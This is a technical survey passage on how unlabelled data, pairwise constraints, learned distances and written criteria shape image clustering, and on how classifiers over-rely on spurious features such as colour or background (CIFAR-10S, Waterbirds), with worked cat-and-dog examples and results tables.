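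Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, study a learner that knows the distribution of the unlabelled data perfectly but makes no assumption about the labels. For simple rules on a line, such as a single threshold, and a smooth distribution, this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjecture that something similar holds in general. Perfect knowledge of how saturation varies across all photographs would then save few labels, unless the user also knew how saturation relates to the animal. This doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues, whose gains come from assuming such a relation.

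Even if each class forms one well-behaved group, the gap between the groups may not be the best place to separate them. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes that follow bell curves. One has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The data are sparsest at about 2.4, but the best threshold is about 1.7. Splitting the data at the sparsest point raises the error from 8.5% to about 11%. (The published figures, 0.17 and 0.21, are twice as high because they are the sum of the two classes' error rates, not the average.) If both curves have standard deviation 1 and their means are 2 apart, the best threshold is exactly where the data are densest.

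Theorists are still working out how many labels unlabelled data can save. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) examines this question for learners that must compete with error rates they could certify, and also examines whether a method that saves labels could run in a reasonable time.

### Whether the label causes the input

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the value of unlabelled data depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. If the inputs cause the label, the process that turns inputs into labels should be independent of how often each input occurs. A more precise estimate of p(x) then gives no information about p(y | x), so semi-supervised learning is pointless. If the label causes the inputs, p(x) contains information about the label. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of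 a 7, so images of digits form groups that reflect the intended digit.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested this on other researchers' published results. For regression, where the label is a number, they judged the label to be a cause of the inputs in seven datasets and an effect of them in nine. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven of the first kind (p = 0.0156) but usually made little difference in the other nine (p = 0.65). The first p-value is the lowest that a two-sided test of this type can give with seven datasets. The classification results suggested the same pattern, but the inputs were judged to cause the label in only one of eight datasets in one collection and three of 26 in another. Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective and the whole analysis preliminary. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) later reported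 the same pattern in language tasks, based on a deciphering experiment and a review of published results.

The animal in front of the camera is a cause of the photograph, so by this argument unlabelled photographs may help to separate cats from dogs. But the type of film is also a cause. Both affect the distribution of the photographs, and an algorithm can't use the causal direction to identify which one the user wants.

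### Pseudo-labels and mismatched samples

Many current methods train on pseudo-labels, which are a model's own guesses for the unlabelled data, instead of naming clusters, an idea that goes back to the 1960s. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) warns that inaccurate pseudo-labels bias training, and that a model can ignore correct labels from a minority group because the wrong guesses outnumber them. Prediction-powered methods address this by measuring, on the labelled examples, how much the training loss changes when true labels replace the guesses, and adding that difference to the loss on the unlabelled data. If the guesses follow only colour in the balanced pile, the labelled photographs will show that half the guesses are wrong. Earlier methods of this kind had to fix the weight of the pseudo-labels in advance, assuming their quality was known,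 whereas the 2025 method adjusts the weight during training.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines when a strong "student" model outperforms the weaker "teacher" model that supplies its pseudo-labels after learning from labelled data. If a minority group, such as colour dogs and greyscale cats in the kennel club pile, makes up the same share of the labelled and unlabelled data, the student always improves on the teacher, given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the improvement shrinks as the square of the difference grows, and it may disappear. Retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about restored some of the benefit.

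The user who labelled 20 photographs of each kind from the kennel club pile created such a mismatch, because the minority group makes up half of the labelled photographs but only 10% of the pile. Balanced labels may still be worth using, since Liu and colleagues' result concerns how much the student gains over its teacher, and a teacher trained on balanced labels may be better to begin with.

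## How can a few labels or a written criterion change the grouping?

A user who dislikes the colour clusters can steer the algorithm towards another grouping by labelling a few photographs or describing the desired distinction in words. This works best when the new information changes how the algorithm measures similarity. Constraints on individual photographs often leave the other photographs in the same groups as before.

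### Constraints on pairs

Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001), in *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge*, let the user give k-means two kinds of constraint:

- **Must-link.** Two items have to be in the same cluster.
- **Cannot-link.** Two items must not be in the same cluster.

Their algorithm, COP-KMEANS, first derives any further constraints that the given ones imply. For example, if A must be with B, and B can't be with C, then A can't be with C either. The algorithm then runs like ordinary k-means, except that it assigns each item to the nearest centre the constraints allow. If they allow none for some item, the algorithm stops without returning a partition.

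Labels produce such constraints, because two labelled cats must be together and a cat and a dog must be apart. But in the balanced pile of 400 photographs at (±3, ±1), with colour on the first axis, it takes many labels to change the result. If the user labels ten photographs of each combination of colour and animal, the algorithm can put the labelled cats in one cluster and the labelled dogs in the other, and still sort the remaining 360 photographs by colour. That gives J = 2.7, far below the 9 for a clean split by animal. The split by animal has the lower J only once the user has labelled more than 320 of the 400 photographs.

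Experiments on real data show the same gap between constrained items and the rest. Wagstaff and colleagues measured accuracy with the Rand index, the share of all pairs of items on which two partitions agree, whether by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. Two unrelated, even splits into two groups agree on about half of all pairs, so 50% is the chance level there. They generated random constraints from the true labels and also measured accuracy on held-out items that no constraint affected:

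| Dataset | Constraints | Accuracy without constraints | With constraints, all items | With constraints, held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean | 100 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Mushroom | 100 | 69% | 96% | 82% |
| Parts of speech | 100 | 58% | 87% | 70% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500 | 51% | 92% | 56% |

On the tic-tac-toe boards, most of the improvement comes directly from the constraints, which determine the grouping of 80% of the pairs before any clustering. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest that this dataset is hard because whether a player has won depends on relations between squares, which constraints on pairs of boards don't express.

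Constraints work much better when a general rule can produce them in bulk. Wagstaff and colleagues also used COP-KMEANS to find the lanes of a road from the GPS positions of cars. They required points from a single pass of a car to be grouped together unless the car changed lanes, and points at least four metres apart across the road to be placed in different lanes. On 20 stretches of road, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 98.6%, although the rules alone determined whether points belonged together for only about half of the pairs.

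### Learning the distance from pairs

The user's pairs can also change the distance itself. Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002), in *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, point out that a user who dislikes the result of k-means may have to adjust the distance measure by hand. Their algorithm learns it from pairs that the user calls similar and, optionally, pairs that the user calls dissimilar. The distance has the form

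d(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ A (x − y) )

where the matrix A sets how much each direction counts. If A is diagonal, it simply gives each axis a weight. *Distance metric learning vs Fisher discriminant analysis* (2008) describes the optimisation as follows: choose A to minimise the sum of squared distances between similar pairs, while the distances between dissimilar pairs add up to at least 1. Without this condition, the algorithm could bring similar pairs together by shrinking every distance to zero.

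Now suppose the user marks one colour cat, at (3, 1), and one greyscale cat, at (−3, 1), as similar. They differ only along the colour axis, so the way to bring them closer is to shrink that axis:

| Colour axis multiplied by | Distance between the two cats | J, split by colour | J, split by animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
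| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best k-means split changes from colour to animal when the two cats marked as similar are closer than 2 units, the distance between a cat and a dog with the same colour status. The optimisation reduces the distance between the two cats to zero. If the user also marks a colour photograph of a cat and one of a dog as dissimilar, the optimisation removes the colour axis and keeps the animal axis. One similar pair therefore regroups all the photographs, because the new distance applies to every one of them.

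The example makes the task easy because the two cats are identical apart from colour. Suppose they also differ by 4 units in brightness. A full matrix A can make their distance zero by ignoring only the direction in which they differ, a mixture of colour and brightness. Two photographs that differ only in colour status would then still be about 3.3 units apart, further than a cat and a dog. Removing the rest takes another pair with a different mixture. A diagonal A has to drop both axes, so one pair is enough, but a pair of cats with different ears would make it drop ear shape as well. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and about half of random pairs of cats in the balanced pile have the same colour status, so those pairs contain no information about whether to ignore it.

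### Marking a difference as irrelevant

Sometimes it is easier to supply examples of what doesn't matter. In *Extracting relevant structures with side information*, Chechik and Tishby (2002) use a second dataset that contains the unwanted structure but not the wanted structure. For example, researchers looking for disease subtypes in gene activity could add measurements from healthy people, so that the clusters don't reflect differences also found among healthy people.

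The method groups items X into clusters T so as to minimise

I(X; T) − β [ I(T; Y⁺) − γ I(T; Y⁻) ]

Here Y⁺ is the data of interest and Y⁻ is the side data. The first term rewards compression, and β sets the weight of information relative to compression. The factor γ sets the penalty for information about the side data. When γ = 0, the formula reduces to an older method called the information bottleneck.

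To apply this to the photographs, let X be small image patches, each either tinted or grey and either pointed or rounded. Suppose that grouping the patches by tint gives 1 bit about which cat or dog photograph a patch came from, and grouping by shape gives 0.53 bits. The side data are landscapes, half in colour and half in greyscale, for which tint again gives 1 bit and shape gives none. Both groupings compress the patches equally, so only the bracket matters. It is 1 − γ for tint and 0.53 for shape, so the method groups by shape once γ is above 0.47. The user only needs data that contain the unwanted partition, whereas Gondek and Hofmann's non-redundant clustering requires the user to know the partition itself.

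Chechik and Tishby tested the method on messages from two very similar newsgroups, one about IBM PC hardware and one about Mac hardware, with messages from four science newsgroups as side data. The algorithm grouped the 2,000 most frequent words, then used the most informative groups to divide the messages in two. The side data raised mean accuracy from about 55% to about 63%, a modest gain given that guessing would be right half the time. They also warn that the choice of side data can change the result considerably. If the side data contained wolves and lynxes instead of landscapes, the method would probably penalise some of the features that separate dogs from cats.

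### Four groupings of the same images

Most image collections have labels for only one grouping, so you can't tell from a high score whether a method followed the user's labels or would have found that grouping anyway. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, built the Clevr-4 collection to separate these possibilities. Each of its 8,400 computer-generated images shows one to ten objects that share the same shape, texture and colour. The software chose the shape, texture, colour and number of objects independently, each from ten options, so knowing one gives practically no information about the others. The objects' size, position and orientation also vary at random.

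Accuracy here is the share of images in the right cluster under the best possible matching between clusters and categories:

ACC = max over matchings Π of (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = Π(yᵢ)]

where ŷᵢ is the cluster of image i, yᵢ is its true category, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. With ten equal categories, a random grouping would score 10% under a fixed matching. Choosing the best matching after the fact raises this to roughly 11%.

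Vaze and colleagues ran k-means on the representations of ten pretrained networks, including these seven:

| Network | Shape | Texture | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.1% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Trained with labels on ImageNet-21K | 96.2% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| DINO | 86.2% | 16.0% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| CLIP | 78.7% | 12.4% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| MoCo v2 | 77.5% | 13.0% | 12.3% | 18.8% |
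| SwAV | 65.5% | 13.1% | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| MAE | 13.5% | 15.1% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

Nine of the ten networks grouped the images mainly by shape. CLIP was one of them, which would be expected if captions mention objects more often than colours, but networks trained without captions preferred shape just as strongly. The exception was MAE, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. This may be because it can't fill in a patch correctly without getting the colour right. The newest network tested was DINOv2, from 2023, so the results may not hold for later ones.

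A representation can contain a feature and still score near chance on it. When Vaze and colleagues removed the three strongest principal components from MAE's representation, its accuracy on shape rose almost sevenfold, while its accuracy on colour fell. MAE had already represented shape, but colour dominated the distances between images.

### Labels for half of the categories

Vaze and colleagues then tested whether labels could select the partition, in a task called generalised category discovery. The system gets labels for five of the ten categories in one partition, for example five of the colours. It has to infer that the grouping is by colour and sort the unlabelled images into all ten colours. The labels cover half of the images in those five categories, or about a quarter of the collection, which is much more supervision than a single pair of cats.

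Labels had limited effect when the representation stayed fixed. Vaze and colleagues tried a version of k-means that always assigns labelled images to the cluster of their category. This helped on some partitions but couldn't overcome the biases from pretraining. Similarly, a few dozen constraints couldn't overcome the effect of colour in the cats and dogs example.

Labels helped much more when training could change the representation. SimGCD, a method from other researchers, trains a network with a contrastive loss on all images and pulls together labelled images of the same category. At the same time, it trains a classifier, using its prediction for each of two altered copies of an image as a pseudo-label for the other. Vaze and colleagues compared training from a small network with random weights (a ResNet18), from MAE, and from DINOv2.

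| Partition | Random weights | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Colour | 96.7% | 99.9% | 87.4% |
| Texture | 58.1% | 54.1% | 76.5% |
| Count | 67.6% | 53.0% | 51.3% |

With DINOv2, accuracy on colour reached 87.4%, up from 11.6% for k-means on its original representation. The labels largely overrode the bias towards shape, but the small network without pretraining still did better on colour, and much better on count. Vaze and colleagues conclude that a network can inherit biases from pretraining that are hard to overcome. However, they retrained only the last block of MAE and DINOv2 but trained the whole ResNet18, so some of the deficit may come from the frozen layers. Training all the layers of the larger networks would help to settle this. Pretraining also sometimes helped. DINOv2 gave the best result on texture, although k-means on its original representation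 had performed at chance.

The small network learned from the labels which feature to group by, but it scored low on texture and count because it couldn't always tell apart categories for which it had no labelled examples. On both partitions, it sorted about 95% of the images from labelled categories correctly, but only 40.2% of those with new textures and 53.9% of those with new counts. It did much better with new colours, sorting 95.1% of those images correctly.

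Vaze and colleagues attributed the problem to unreliable pseudo-labels for the new categories. Their own method, μGCD, takes its pseudo-labels from a "teacher" whose weights are a slow-moving average of those of the network being trained, which makes the pseudo-labels more stable. Starting from random weights, μGCD reached 69.8% on texture, 75.5% on count and 99.5% on colour, but was slightly worse than SimGCD on shape, at 94.9%. The same ResNet18 averaged 99.0% when trained with labels for every category, so the network's size did not limit μGCD's results.

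Augmentation can also reduce accuracy by altering the feature that the labels describe. Random colour changes reduced a simpler method's accuracy on the colour partition to 26.1%, and covering parts of the image, which can hide objects, reduced its accuracy on object count from 65.2% to 46.6%.

On real photographs, how much labels help also depends on how well the representation already suits the task. K-means on DINOv2's representation scored 67.6% on 200 species of birds, and μGCD with labels for half of the species raised this only to 74.0%. On car models, the same two methods scored 29.4% and 76.1%. On a benchmark like the one for birds, a method could therefore seem good at following labels when most of its success came from the pretrained representation.

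### Criteria in words

A user who can name the distinction may not need labels. Kwon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*, combined two kinds of model: a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, and a language model. The user supplies the images, the number of clusters and a short criterion such as "location". The method then works in steps:

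1. The vision-language model describes every image, with a focus on the criterion.
2. The language model gives each description a short label, and then merges the labels into the requested number of named categories.
3. The language model assigns each description to one of the categories.

The user looks at the result and, if necessary, rewrites the criterion and starts again. Kwon and colleagues treat this revision as part of the method, so the method isn't unsupervised in the classical sense.

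They compared it with SCAN, the method that groups an image with its nearest neighbours and has no way to take a criterion into account:

| Images | Criterion | Clusters | SCAN | Text criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People doing things | Action | 40 | 39.7% | 77.4% |
| People doing things | Location | 10 | 35.9% | 82.2% |
| People doing things | Mood | 4 | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| People with instruments | Instrument | 7 | 63.2% | 96.4% |
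| People with instruments | Instrument | 2 | 85.0% | 97.7% |
| People with instruments | Location | 2 | 51.2% | 91.4% |

A person labelled 1,000 random images from the first collection by location and mood to provide the correct answers. With the criterion "instrument" and two clusters, the method produced brass and strings, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

The first step matters most, because the later steps use only the descriptions it produces. Kwon and colleagues got poor results when they used a captioning model that can't take a criterion into account. If a caption is only "a cat on a sofa", no language model can determine from it whether the photograph was in colour. That omission is useful to someone who wants to group by animal, since colour can't affect the clusters if the descriptions leave it out.

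The models might have seen the test images during training, so Kwon and colleagues also generated 1,000 new images in the style of CIFAR-10. Their method scored 98.7% on these and 91.0% on the real CIFAR-10, which they took as evidence against contamination. But SCAN's score also rose, from 88.3% to 98.9%. The generated images were evidently easier, so the comparison can't rule out that familiarity with the real images helped the method.

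### Can a written criterion override a more salient feature?

The best evidence that a written criterion can change the grouping comes from the photographs of musical instruments. SCAN divided them into two groups that matched brass and strings 85.0% of the time but indoors and outdoors only 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance, so the instrument was the more salient feature for SCAN. With "location" as the criterion, Kwon and colleagues' method grouped the same photographs by location with 91.4% accuracy. This comparison doesn't show that the instrument was also more salient to the vision-language model, which represents the photographs differently.

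Kwon and colleagues also tested an explicit instruction to ignore a feature. They took 160 photographs of craftsmen, labourers, dancers and gardeners, with 20 men and 20 women for each occupation. With the criterion "occupation", the method tended to misclassify male craftsmen as labourers. The researchers then told it to disregard gender and focus on the activity. The gap between the shares of men and women in each cluster changed as follows:

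| Cluster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Craftsman | 27.2% | 4.4% |
| Labourer | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Gardener | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Dancer | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The instruction seems to have worked for craftsmen and labourers but hardly changed the result for gardeners. The sample is small. In a cluster of 40, a gap of 10 percentage points means 22 people of one gender and 18 of the other. The new prompt also added a focus on activity, so the improvement may have come from that rather than from the instruction to ignore gender.

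### Language models that revise the categories

Newer systems can check and revise their categories before they assign anything to them. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) presents one such system for collections of text. Texts, like images, can be grouped in several ways. Academic abstracts, for instance, can be grouped by topic, method or dataset. The user can supply a range for the number of clusters and a description of the purpose, such as "cluster by issue type". A coordinating language model passes this description to several others, which read samples of the texts, draft categories, merge the drafts, and test the result on texts that none of them has seen. The coordinator chooses the order of these steps as it goes, whereas earlier systems fixed it in advance.

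The coordinator normally accepts the categories when at least 85% of the unseen texts fit one of them, the average confidence in each category is high, and a critic finds no serious problem. Coverage and confidence measure how easily the texts fit the categories, not whether the user wants them. Dividing photographs into colour and greyscale would score nearly perfectly on both. Only the critic compares the categories with the user's stated purpose, and it can't do so if the user doesn't state one.

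On seven collections, the system's average adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 47% higher than that of the best earlier method. This average doesn't isolate the effect of the written purpose. Two of the seven tests group assistant queries from the same source, one by 60 user intentions and the other by 18 broader subject areas, but these groupings differ mainly in how fine the categories are. None of the tests compares independent groupings of the same texts. For images, one could give a system like Kwon and colleagues' the criteria "shape", "texture", "colour" and "count" on Clevr-4, and measure for each criterion how closely the clusters follow the other three features.

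## What happens when colour is correlated with the labels?

When colour is correlated with the labels, a network trained on them tends to rely too much on colour and makes more mistakes on images that break the pattern. Training on labelled images that break the pattern can correct this. If colour and class coincide in every labelled image, a rule based on colour and a rule based on the object fit the labels equally well, and choosing between them requires new information.

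### Ten classes with skewed colour

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) built CIFAR-10S to measure this effect. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and they converted half of these images to greyscale. In five classes, 95% of the images stayed in colour, and in the other five only 5% did.

Colour status then gives 0.71 bits of information about the class. Half of the images are in colour, so the uncertainty about colour status is 1 bit, and knowing the class reduces it to 0.29 bits. Identifying one class out of ten takes 3.32 bits, so colour status isn't enough to identify the class, but it can be used to predict which group of five contains the class with 95% accuracy.

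The test set contains every CIFAR-10 test image twice, once in colour and once in greyscale, so colour status is useless there. Wang and colleagues trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, on three versions of the training data and tested it on the colour images:

| Training images | Accuracy on colour images |
|---|---|
| All in colour | 95.1% |
| All in greyscale | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10S | 89.0% |

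The network trained only on greyscale images scored four points higher than the network trained on CIFAR-10S. Converting CIFAR-10S to greyscale produces exactly the greyscale training set, so CIFAR-10S contains all the information in that set plus colour information, which made the result worse.

The errors follow a pattern. On colour test images, the network trained on CIFAR-10S mostly predicts the five classes that were usually in colour.

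These predictions can be reasonable given the training data. Suppose that cats are one of the mostly colour classes and dogs one of the mostly greyscale ones, with 4,750 colour images of cats in the training set and 250 of dogs. Colour then makes a cat 19 times as likely as a dog. If the shape in a colour image makes a dog five times as likely as a cat, the combined odds are 19 to 5 in favour of a cat, or 79%. In the test set, where colour is unrelated to the class, the same image has an 83% probability of showing a dog. If the shape favours a dog by more than 19 to 1, colour doesn't change the prediction, which would explain why the network still gets most images right.

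The damage is much greater when labels are scarce. In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) kept only 5% of CIFAR-10S, or 250 images per class, about 12 of them with the unusual colour status. Accuracy on colour images fell to 41.0%, compared with 65.6% for a network trained on greyscale versions of the same images. The gap grew from 4 points to almost 25. With so little data, the network probably recognises shapes less reliably and so relies more on colour.

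### Corrections that use the colour status

If the user knows which training images are in colour, there are several ways to correct for the skew. Wang and colleagues compared them:

| Method | Colour images | Greyscale images | Mean | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial removal, uniform confusion | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 0.101 |
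| Adversarial removal, gradient reversal | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 0.094 |
| Twenty classes with correction | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 0.040 |
| Separate classifiers, summed scores | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.004 |

The bias score is zero if the network predicts each class equally often for colour and greyscale images. A score of 0.074 means that, on average, 57.4% of the images assigned to a class are of the more common type in that class, colour or greyscale.

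Oversampling draws the rare images more often, until half the images drawn from each class are in colour. It adds no new images, so the network trains on the same 250 greyscale cats repeatedly and may memorise them. Random cropping and mirroring helped to prevent this. Without them, accuracy was only 79.2%.

The method with twenty classes treats colour cats and greyscale cats, for example, as different classes during training. It divides each predicted probability by how common that combination of object and colour was in the training data, which removes the 19-to-1 preference, and then adds the two probabilities for each object. Without the division, accuracy was 87.3%, slightly below standard training.

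The most accurate method gives a single network two ten-output classifiers, one trained on colour images and the other on greyscale images. Both kinds of image train the shared representation. At test time, the method adds the two classifiers' scores for each class. Using only the classifier that matches the test image's colour status gave 88.9% accuracy, because for half of the classes each classifier was trained on just 250 examples per class. Adding the scores brings in the other classifier, which was trained on 4,750 examples of each of those classes.

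Even this method scored lower than the network trained entirely on greyscale images, which scored 93.0% on colour images. A user who knew that colour was the problem would therefore have done better to convert the whole training set to greyscale. That is possible only because a fixed formula can remove colour from an image, which isn't true of attributes such as a person's gender. Wang and colleagues warn that colour is a much simpler case than gender.

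They repeated the comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which attributes such as smiling are correlated with gender. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it. Oversampling did best this time, with 77.6%, followed by the separate classifiers with 76.3%, standard training with 74.7% and adversarial removal with 71.9%. The correlation in CelebA is weaker, and there are more photographs of the rarer combinations, so memorising them is less of a risk. In another test, which replaced greyscale images with pictures from ImageNet, oversampling did slightly worse than standard training. The best correction depends on how many exceptions the training data contain and how different they look, but adversarial removal reduced accuracy in all three tests.

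### Why removing colour status lowers accuracy

Adversarial training is meant to make a network's representation uninformative about whether an image was in colour. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict this from the representation. The main network learns to recognise the objects while making the adversary's predictions as poor as possible.

Wang and colleagues blame redundant encoding, meaning that other features together can reveal the feature the user wants to remove. A bank might hide an applicant's gender, but someone could still guess it if the applicant last worked as a nurse. Removing the employment history as well would discard information the bank needs.

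They tested whether this applies to colour with a network trained only on colour images, so that colour status could not be correlated with any class during training. A linear probe could still tell new colour images from greyscale ones with 82% accuracy. Features that help to recognise objects evidently respond differently when the colour is missing. For instance, a detector for ginger fur helps to recognise cats but never responds to a greyscale photograph. The network could not stop encoding colour status without weakening such features.

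There is a further cost, which follows from the correlation itself. If a representation Z is independent of colour status C in the training data, then the information it contains about the class Y is limited to

I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | C) = 3.32 − 0.71 = 2.61 bits

On CIFAR-10S, a representation that identified every class perfectly would also reveal colour status with 95% accuracy, so it could not be independent of colour status. An adversary that enforced complete independence would therefore force the network to lose at least 0.71 bits of information about the class.

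The adversary removed only part of the colour information. A linear classifier could predict colour status from the representation with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards. The network also lost accuracy, and its bias score rose.

This limit doesn't apply if the user only requires independence within each class, so that colour cats have the same distribution of representations as greyscale cats. A perfect object classifier meets that requirement. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, tried this with a small network on a version of CIFAR-10S with 80% skew. For each class, they matched the representations of colour images and of greyscale images to the average for that class in a previously trained network. The last column shows the largest difference between colour and greyscale accuracy in any class:

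| Method | Accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.6% | 31.3 points |
| Adversarial removal | 62.5% | 23.1 points |
| Balanced sampling | 82.7% | 7.1 points |
| Matching within classes | 82.8% | 6.1 points |

Matching within classes did far better than adversarial removal, but it also used balanced sampling, which achieved almost the same result on its own. Adversarial removal probably reduces accuracy by less than the 62.5% figure suggests, because Jung and colleagues chose its settings to minimise the largest gap, not to maximise accuracy.

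### Predictivity and availability

The calculation with cats and dogs assumes that the network weighs colour and shape correctly for its training data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, show that networks often give one feature more weight than the data justify. They distinguish two properties:

- **Predictivity** is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data.
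- **Availability** is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

In CIFAR-10S, colour status is highly available because it affects every part of the image. A small patch of sky or grass is enough to detect it, whereas recognising a cat means combining many patches. Robinson and colleagues found that even an untrained network represents colour well.

Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of availability with artificial data. Each example had two features, a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was at most as reliable. They multiplied each feature by a factor that set its availability, and spread it over a vector of 100 numbers. They compared the trained networks with the best possible classifier for the data. Because that classifier also relies somewhat on the shortcut feature, they counted only the reliance beyond this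 as bias.

When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the one with the larger factor. When the shortcut feature was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the factor, they still relied on it too much. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Linear networks showed much less, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

They also derived this result mathematically for very wide networks with two layers. Let a be a feature's factor and μ the distance of each class mean from zero, in standard deviations, so that a larger μ means higher predictivity. In a network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type that sets negative values to zero, the difference between the sensitivities to features 1 and 2 has the same sign as

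(a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)²

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's factor is more than 1.24 times the other's. In a linear network, the difference is always zero. The derivation uses several approximations, and the formula gives the direction of the preference but not its size.

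Rescaling an axis also changed the result of k-means, which uses no labels. Here the core feature predicts the labels better than colour does, but a nonlinear network may still rely more on colour.

Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the class more reliably. This may be why networks often use the background of a photograph, which usually takes up more space than the object.

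Geirhos and colleagues compare networks' tendency to learn easy features to the principle of least effort in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". The effort a word takes depends on the speaker's anatomy and experience, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network's architecture and training data similarly affect which features are easy for it to learn.

A feature's availability, meaning how easy it is to learn, is hard to separate in practice from how well it predicts the labels. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased. A feature can therefore look easy to learn partly because it predicts the labels well.

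### Waterbirds and the worst group

Waterbirds, a benchmark by Sagawa and colleagues, has two classes, landbirds and waterbirds. Most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. Accuracy over all images can hide a failure on the exceptions, so researchers usually also report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard training reached 84.7% accuracy on average but only 51.1% on the worst group, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

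Availability matters here too. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on samples from Waterbirds in which the bird itself indicated the right label 99% of the time, and varied how reliable the background was. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds in unusual places fell much more sharply than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose when the researchers made the birds larger, removed patches of the background, or removed the background's colour. The network therefore relied on the background partly because of its colour.

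Waterbirds contains another shortcut, because landbirds greatly outnumber waterbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that a ResNet-18 without pretraining learned this imbalance as a separate shortcut. A test for the feature a network learns first can therefore miss a second shortcut that it learns later.

Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues also proposed, minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error:

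minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here θ is the network's weights, n_g is the number of images in group g, the sum runs over those images, and ℓ is the loss on one image. In the kennel club pile, the rule "colour means cat" is wrong on 10% of the photographs overall but on all the colour photographs of dogs and greyscale photographs of cats. Suppose a rule based on shape is wrong on 15% of every group. Standard training selects the colour rule because its overall error is lower (10% against 15%), while group-robust training selects the shape rule because its error on the worst group is lower (15% against 100%).

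This works only while the groups have different training losses. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings the loss to zero in every group. Wang and colleagues saw this happen on CIFAR-10S with both standard training and oversampling. Sagawa and colleagues therefore emphasised regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit individual images.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it in 2022 and argued that it is enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations. The user trains the network normally, keeps its representation, and fits a new final layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common.

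Suppose the representation places the four kinds of photograph at (±3, ±1) as before, and the final layer adds the colour and animal coordinates and predicts "cat" if the sum is positive. A colour photograph of a dog, at (3, −1), has a sum of 2, so the network classifies it as a cat. The user then fits a new final layer on ten photographs of each kind. Colour is unrelated to the label in these 40 photographs, so the best weight for colour is zero. The same photograph now scores −1, and the network classifies it as a dog. If the representation had contained no information about the animal, no final layer could have recovered it.

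Both methods need someone to record the background or colour status of at least some images. Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, tried to do without this information on CIFAR-10S. They sampled several versions of a network's weights during training, measured how much their predictions for each image varied, and gave more weight to the images whose predictions varied most. Images with the unusual colour status were 5% of the data but 20% of the most uncertain tenth, which therefore contained about 40% of them. Mean accuracy rose to 89.2%, compared with 88.1% for the same kind of network without the weighting and 88.5% for standard training, a small gain that is about the same as from oversampling.

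Self-supervised learning can help when there are few exceptions to the correlation. On their reduced version of CIFAR-10S, Mazumder and colleagues also trained the network to match two altered copies of each image and to reproduce the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. This training, combined with separate classifiers for colour and greyscale images, raised accuracy on colour images from 41.0% to 66.4%, close to the 66.5% reached by a network trained only on colour images.

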